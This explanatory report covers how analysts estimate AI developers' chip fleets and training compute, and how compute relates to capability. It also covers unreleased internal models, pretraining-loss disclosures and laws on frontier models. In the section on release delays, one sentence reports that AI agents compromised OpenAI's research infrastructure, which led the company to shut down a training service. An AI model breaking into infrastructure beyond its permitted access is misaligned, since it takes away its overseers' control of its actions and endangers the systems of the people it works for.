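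The estimate for Horinger is much less certain because Cottier and Bye inferred its chips from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened, whereas SpaceX disclosed the chips at Colossus 2 in its stock market filing. The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, so Horinger is far smaller even at the upper end. The gap has probably widened since, as Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e in late November, which would put Horinger at about 5.5%. Because SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2, these are comparisons of sites rather than developers.

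They also do not measure China's total. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and in June Epoch AI estimated that a third, Alibaba's Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100 equivalents. A country can also spread its chips over many smaller sites.

### How SemiAnalysis counts

SemiAnalysis uses many of the same methods and sells the results. Its estimate for Colossus 2 nearly matched Epoch's. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025 and estimated that they provided about 200 MW of cooling, enough for 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch counted 121 chillers two weeks later and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX later reported about 110,000 chips and 210 MW for the first cluster in its filing, which supports both estimates.

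SemiAnalysis and Epoch rank data centres differently mainly because they group buildings differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis gave its top two places at the start of the year to groups of Google sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. New Carlisle came fourth, although Epoch expected it to be the first site to reach 1 GW. SemiAnalysis combines campuses if fast networks allow a developer to train one model across them, so its Omaha entry includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa. Epoch generally treats buildings more than about 10 kilometres apart as separate data centres, and its Omaha entry has only 237 MW.

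SemiAnalysis also included ordinary cloud computing in that ranking, whereas Epoch counts only the capacity of AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus sites had more than 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW served AI. The larger figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how much electricity Google's sites need, but using it for AI capacity would roughly double the estimate for Columbus.

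Estimates also disagree because they use different dates. SemiAnalysis tracks when a building is ready for chips, and notes that the chips start running later. It expected Colossus 2 to overtake Meta's and Anthropic's largest clusters in data centre capacity by the third quarter of 2025. Epoch counts no computing power at Colossus 2 until 19 October, when it believes the first chips came online.

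SemiAnalysis covers about 5,000 facilities, far more than Epoch, and uses property records and freedom of information requests as well as images and permits. But only paying clients can see the full data. Epoch publishes its calculations for individual sites, so readers can check its figures, for example by recounting the cooling fans.

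## What computing power says about capability

Most of a developer's chips never work on the final version of a new model, and the rest run well below their top speed. Developers also differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of training. Computing power is therefore a good guide to how AI progresses over several years, but a poor way to rank companies with similarly sized chip fleets.

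### From a fleet of chips to a finished model

A developer first has to divide its chips between serving customers and research and development (R&D). OpenAI's split is the best documented. Epoch AI pieced together the 2024 figures from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, and later added an estimate for 2025:

| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
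| R&D | about $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | about $8.3 billion |
| R&D's share | 74% | about half |

The 2024 figures are partly forecasts, because the documents date from September of that year. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

OpenAI's cost of serving customers more than quadrupled in a year. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, use OpenAI's revenue and reported profit margin to calculate a similar figure for 2025, $8.8 billion. They estimate that 40–50% of that money was spent on serving people who don't pay. Free users therefore took up between a fifth and a quarter of all OpenAI's compute.

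The even split for 2025 may understate research's share. OpenAI's accounts, as reported by TechSpot, show that $10.59 billion of its R&D spending went to Microsoft. If all of that paid for computing, R&D accounted for at least 65% of the $16.3 billion total.

Only a small part of R&D compute goes to final training runs, which produce the models a developer releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and final runs used 22.6% and 12.3% of it, respectively. Developers learn from the experiments which methods are worth using in an expensive final run.

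The last loss is in utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed used for productive training calculations. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They assume a much lower share for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more failed jobs and idle time.

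Final training runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. At 15–35% utilisation, they performed about 1–2.5% of the operations that all the chips OpenAI paid for could in theory have done. The largest training runs of two developers with equal chip fleets could easily differ in size by a factor of two or more.

### Estimating one training run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the compute:

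training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training it took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes just the ones used.

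The other method starts from the hardware:

training operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Each chip can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also uses 40% utilisation, but that is above Denain and Wu's range. Many developers have trained with 16-bit numbers, which halves the H100's peak speed. With 16-bit numbers and 15% utilisation, the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a fifth as many.

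Outsiders can rarely use either method on closed models now, because developers seldom publish the size of a model, the number of training tokens, or the number of chips and days. Even for GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI had satellite images of the likely data centre, it estimated a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The highest total in chip-days is 4.6 times the lowest. Epoch says it has little data on closed frontier models since early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

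A larger final training run doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the weaker GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI had found better uses for compute after pretraining. OpenAI's total R&D compute was rising at the time, so the final run alone would have been a misleading measure of its investment.

### How much of the progress comes from compute

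*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It divides performance into the effect of compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's average advantage, and factors specific to each model.

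Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute explained only 32% of the differences among all 809 models, but at the frontier it accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period (Llama 2 70B) and 88% in the last (GPT-4.5).

The frontier result probably exaggerates the role of compute. According to the study's data, training compute grew about 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. At the International AI Safety Report's rate of about fivefold a year, it would have grown only 13-fold. The starting point is too low, since OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months before Llama 2. The end point looks too high. Mertens and colleagues give GPT-4.5 about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, but 100,000 H100s running at full speed for 165 days could perform only 2.8 × 10²⁷. For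 large closed models, they had to rely on one website's rough estimates. Even when they left those estimates out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

The study also excludes models that reason at length before answering, which now lead the rankings. When Mertens and colleagues added ten early models of this kind, compute remained the largest factor but mattered somewhat less.

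Ho and colleagues measured efficiency gains directly, using the capability scores behind the ECI to estimate how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. They first compared Llama models of different sizes within the same generation, which share methods and data, to see how much compute alone improves a model. They then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

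An earlier study of 231 models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Most of these figures are based on models from before 2026, and OpenAI's record of its own pretraining suggests that progress has since sped up.

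If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves three- to sixfold, the two contribute about equally to progress. But their contributions are hard to separate, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute.

### Where the rankings part

An estimate of a developer's chip fleet gives a rough prediction of how far behind the leader that developer should be. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would be a year behind if every developer used the same methods and put the same share of its chips into training. The table applies this to the fleets at the end of 2025 and compares the results with the gaps in ECI scores in September 2026, converted to years at 14 points a year.

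| Developer | Months behind, predicted from compute | Months behind on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | less than 1 |
| Google DeepMind | less than 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 7 | 5 |

The prediction gets the scale of the lags right, since no developer is years behind, but it gets the order wrong. Anthropic did better than its compute predicted, and Google DeepMind did worse. The fleet estimates are uncertain enough to explain some of the errors. If efficiency tripled each year, the predicted lags would be about 60% longer.

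Google DeepMind lagged partly because Gemini 4 was not yet out, and the ECI barely measures its work on video and biology. But a shortage of research chips probably doesn't explain the lag, because Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that DeepMind had more compute for R&D than OpenAI in 2025.

Anthropic had far fewer free users than OpenAI, so the gap in research compute was probably narrower than the gap in total compute. Anthropic may also have had better methods, but outsiders can't separate the two explanations. Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers, Anthropic 9 times and SpaceXAI 13 times. The margins of error are far too wide to rank the three.

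SpaceXAI is the clearest case of a developer with many chips but no leading model. It leases Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A full year at that rate would cost more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. SpaceXAI still had nearly as much compute left as Anthropic was using at the end of that year. The lease suggests that the chips were worth more to a developer with better models and more customers than to their owner.

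Similarly, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, but Meta never released the model.

Chinese developers are much further from the prediction. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. That figure excludes equipment Z.ai owned, but the company says it relied mainly on outside services. A year later, its best model was about seven months behind on the ECI. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, seven months of progress cuts the compute needed to about a third, which explains only a small part of the 23-fold difference in spending.

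Followers can save much of the rest by learning from the leaders. They read published research, hear rumours about what works and can train on the answers of stronger models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A follower that skips failed experiments should be able to use a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and three companies are too few to settle it. Followers can save this way only after someone else has reached the frontier, so Z.ai's low spending doesn't show that it could lead on a similar budget.

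### A leading indicator or a ceiling

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes growing compute as "a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI capabilities". On this view, chips are the best early sign of future capability, because a developer has to install them months before they produce a model, and outsiders can partly count them in the meantime. More chips also allow more experiments, so compute should lead to better methods as well as larger models. The record since 2025 gives this view some support, since the three developers with the most compute at the end of that year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made the three strongest public models of November 2026.

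But good models also bring in the money for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google, and the SpaceX lease followed in May. Someone tracking only Anthropic's chips would have noticed its rise later than its customers did.

The other view is that compute sets a ceiling on capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that a given amount of pretraining compute normally makes possible. The paper fits this ceiling to older models and checks it against newer ones. The ceiling held on four of six benchmarks, with errors below 2%, but it kept rising in mathematics.

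Most models fall below such a boundary, some far below. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, so a difference in skill or luck could easily outweigh the difference in compute.

The ceiling view fits the leading American developers better, since all five had enough compute to build a frontier model but only some did. The indicator view fits better when the differences in compute are large. A company with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute may follow closely behind, but it is unlikely to be the first to reach a new level of capability.

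Neither view gives a lasting threshold for who can compete. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a developer could match the result of the run that used 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year later with about 1 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 17,000 H100s instead of 100,000.

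## Models that a developer has not released

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an internal model that did better on the company's own measurements than anything it sold. Public leaderboards omit such models. Outsiders learn about them from figures the developers choose to publish, a few pre-release tests, and indirect signs such as how much work a company's researchers delegate to AI.

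### Why developers hold models back

After training a model, a developer still has to test it, add safeguards and find enough chips to serve it before selling it, and problems with any of these can delay the release by weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes two interruptions to the company's work on GPT-6 Astra. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack skills.

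A developer may also hold back a large model because it is too expensive to offer to millions of subscribers, even if it is worth running on one important mathematics problem. Secrecy also has commercial value, because competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that publishing even one internal measurement gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Governments can ask a developer to delay a release too, and the public may never hear of the request.

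### How long the delay lasts

Developers rarely say when their staff first used a model, but a few cases have approximate dates:

| Model | First sign of it | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | preview tested in December 2024 | April 2025 | about 4 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 2 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | experiments by late July 2026 | early September 2026 | 5 to 7 weeks |
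| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | mathematics results on 6 October 2026 | by 17 November 2026 | about 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT model | 16 October 2026 | unknown | 24 days if it was Fable 5.2 |

Several of these matches are guesses. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss, a measurement explained below, which suggests that Anthropic built both on the same base. Willison guessed that OpenAI's staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra in late July because the company's spending on AI per researcher rose steeply then. OpenAI attributes its mathematical breakthroughs to a model with a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. The model behind the 722 manuscripts may have been an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, or a different model built on the same base.

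The cases from 2026 suggest that developers typically release a model one to two months after its first use, but this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is too short if the first public sign of a model came weeks after its first use, and too long if the early version was much weaker than the one released. It also excludes models that were never released.

Release delays can distort comparisons between developers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the OpenAI model it matched on the ECI. If OpenAI had used GPT-5.4 Pro internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, the real lag was 6.4 months. If both companies waited two months, the real lag was still 4.4 months.

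### Developers' own scores

Developers usually publish a system card for a major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview introduced an internal version of the ECI. According to the reference page "Epoch AI", this version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The private benchmarks should make the index harder to saturate, but outsiders can't check what those benchmarks measure.

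On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer went further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, also lists the internal index scores, including those of three unreleased models:

| Anthropic model | Internal index | Pretraining loss |
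|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 169.9 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 175.8 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 181.8 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 186.3 | 0.225 |

The September model scored higher than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November, leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so at that rate the lead equals about three and a half months of progress. However, 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September. If Fable 5.2 existed by then, progress was faster and the lead equals only about two months.

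Scores on Anthropic's index are not comparable with scores on Epoch's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both, but Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's and 162.5 on Epoch's. The 7.4-point difference is about half a year of progress at the rate Epoch measured, and it comes entirely from the choice of index. Few models have been tested on both the public and the private benchmarks, so there is little data connecting the two sets. Placing Anthropic's November model at 186 on Epoch's scale would greatly exaggerate its lead over other companies' models.

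Comparisons between developers within Anthropic's index are also unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 points, three fewer than Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configurations. OpenAI published its own index in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel to its September article. Nobody has tested both companies' internal models on the same index.

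Press leaks are even weaker evidence. Soon after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, The Information reported on an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Garlic. According to the report, OpenAI's research chief had told colleagues that Garlic was doing well on the company's coding and reasoning tests compared with Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI chose the tests, and its managers had reason to reassure staff who had been reading about Google's success. The leak is therefore poor evidence that Garlic was better than its competitors, although it is good evidence that the model existed.

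### Outside testing before release

METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Epoch ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on its Erdős problems. Such results are more useful than internal scores for comparing developers, because the tester can give every company's model the same tasks. But the developer decides who gets access, when, and to which version. Testers usually receive a model that is about to come out, so their results arrive only a little earlier than public tests would and don't cover any stronger model the developer plans not to release.

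Developers can also influence what testers publish, as Anthropic could with METR's summary on Mythos 5.2. METR has published a redacted report on Anthropic. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that the full version contains Anthropic's loss figures, though he says he has no private information (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The large capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published for METR in November covers only public models.

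Government institutes also need a developer's cooperation to test its unreleased models. In August 2024, the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. It needed no agreement to assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. An institute may know more about how well a model can carry out cyberattacks than it can safely publish, so a government can have a much better comparison of developers than the public has.

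Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. According to 机器之心, these evaluators could test strong models that are not yet public. That would fill the largest gap in outside testing. To rank the two companies, though, the evaluators would have to run the same tests at both and have permission to publish the results.

### What training records show

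Pretraining loss measures how well a model, before reinforcement learning and other later training, predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in the next. The loss over those two tokens is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, about 2.8 here, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

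On 22 November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

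Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

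Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.732 would take 2.5 to 4 months at the new rate, but about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the old one.

One explanation for the acceleration is that AI is now speeding up research, and another is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then used chips it already had for larger runs, loss would drop sharply without much help from AI.

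Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. From then until the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.04 a year. The rate roughly doubled rather than rising sevenfold, even though Anthropic's researchers also use AI heavily. The comparison is rough because it relies on a few points and, unlike METR's fit for OpenAI, includes an unreleased model.

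The acceleration could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its sample is small, but Mowshowitz himself doubts this explanation. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in its trend. To explain this, METR suggested in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss doesn't measure that ability. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

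Loss is useful for following one developer over time but can't rank several. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which its models may predict unusually well if they have trained on similar code, and Anthropic uses different data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 therefore doesn't show that its models are better than OpenAI's, which have a loss of 0.732. Even if two models predict the same text equally well, the one that splits it into fewer, longer tokens will have a higher average loss per token.

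A shared set of texts with a common unit would solve these problems, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could create one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). But the loss would still not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on capability (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a ranking by loss would have put the weaker model first.

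Loss is also easy to manipulate if a developer wants to look less advanced, for example to stay under an agreed limit. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be highly capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. Kaplan argues that subtler tricks would cost a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, making a model look worse on the ECI would mean either selling a worse product or lying about the results.

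### AI in a developer's own research

If unreleased models are doing a growing share of a developer's research, its future models may improve faster than one would expect from its current ones. OpenAI's September article gives the most detailed figures. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Coding agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that a person worked, whereas before June they had worked less than people did.

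Emberson estimated the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Epoch AI, 5 October) by fitting trend lines whose slopes could change at certain dates. The title gives the result for the most recent period. The median researcher's use grew unevenly. According to Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, it rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June, stayed near that level into July and reached about $600 by late August. Use doubled about every three weeks over the last stretch and every five to six weeks over the whole period. Monthly doubling can't last long, since $600 a day would become almost $2.5 million a day after a year.

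This measures spending rather than progress, because use at list prices goes up when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they get no more done. The agents also still need help. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per active researcher is closer to a measure of research, and it reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and that alone would allow more experiments.

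Anthropic, by contrast, reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Unlike the eightfold increase, which is an observation, his estimate depends on those assumptions. OpenAI's figure is in dollars and Anthropic's is in lines of code, so comparing them can't show which company gains more from AI.

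The forecasters at the AI Futures Project try to estimate the speed-up directly. In a mid-2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast. Anthropic staff surveyed in April had reported an average speed-up of four times, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. The forecasters' simple model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Going from 1.04 to 2 therefore takes between four and five doublings, so disagreement about the current speed-up shifts the forecast by several doubling times.

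Speeding up coding speeds up overall progress by much less. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 80% as long, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that experiments need computing power as well as labour, and that better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with more training compute and data providing the rest. It estimates the overall speed-up at about 1.2 times.

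In November, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one developer's research. That estimate relies heavily on what the developer has revealed about itself. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that this developer is ahead, because others may have gained just as much and published less.

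### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing internal models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model above the compute threshold, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. For models they use internally, they must regularly send summaries of such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public doesn't see them.

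The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models at a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies that have signed the accompanying Code of Practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models around the time it goes on sale. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act uses California's threshold but does not take effect until January 2027.

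The American threshold may miss some of the strongest models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by 机器之心, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, often far fewer, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still fall under the California law if it had trained even one larger model, but the law requires a release report only for models above the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

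These rules give regulators some information about internal models and give the public more detail about tests at launch. They don't require a developer to publish its internal models' scores, its pretraining loss, the date its staff first used a model or how much AI speeds up its research. Such disclosures are voluntary for now, though OpenAI wrote in September that companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz has called on Google and other frontier developers to publish their loss figures too.
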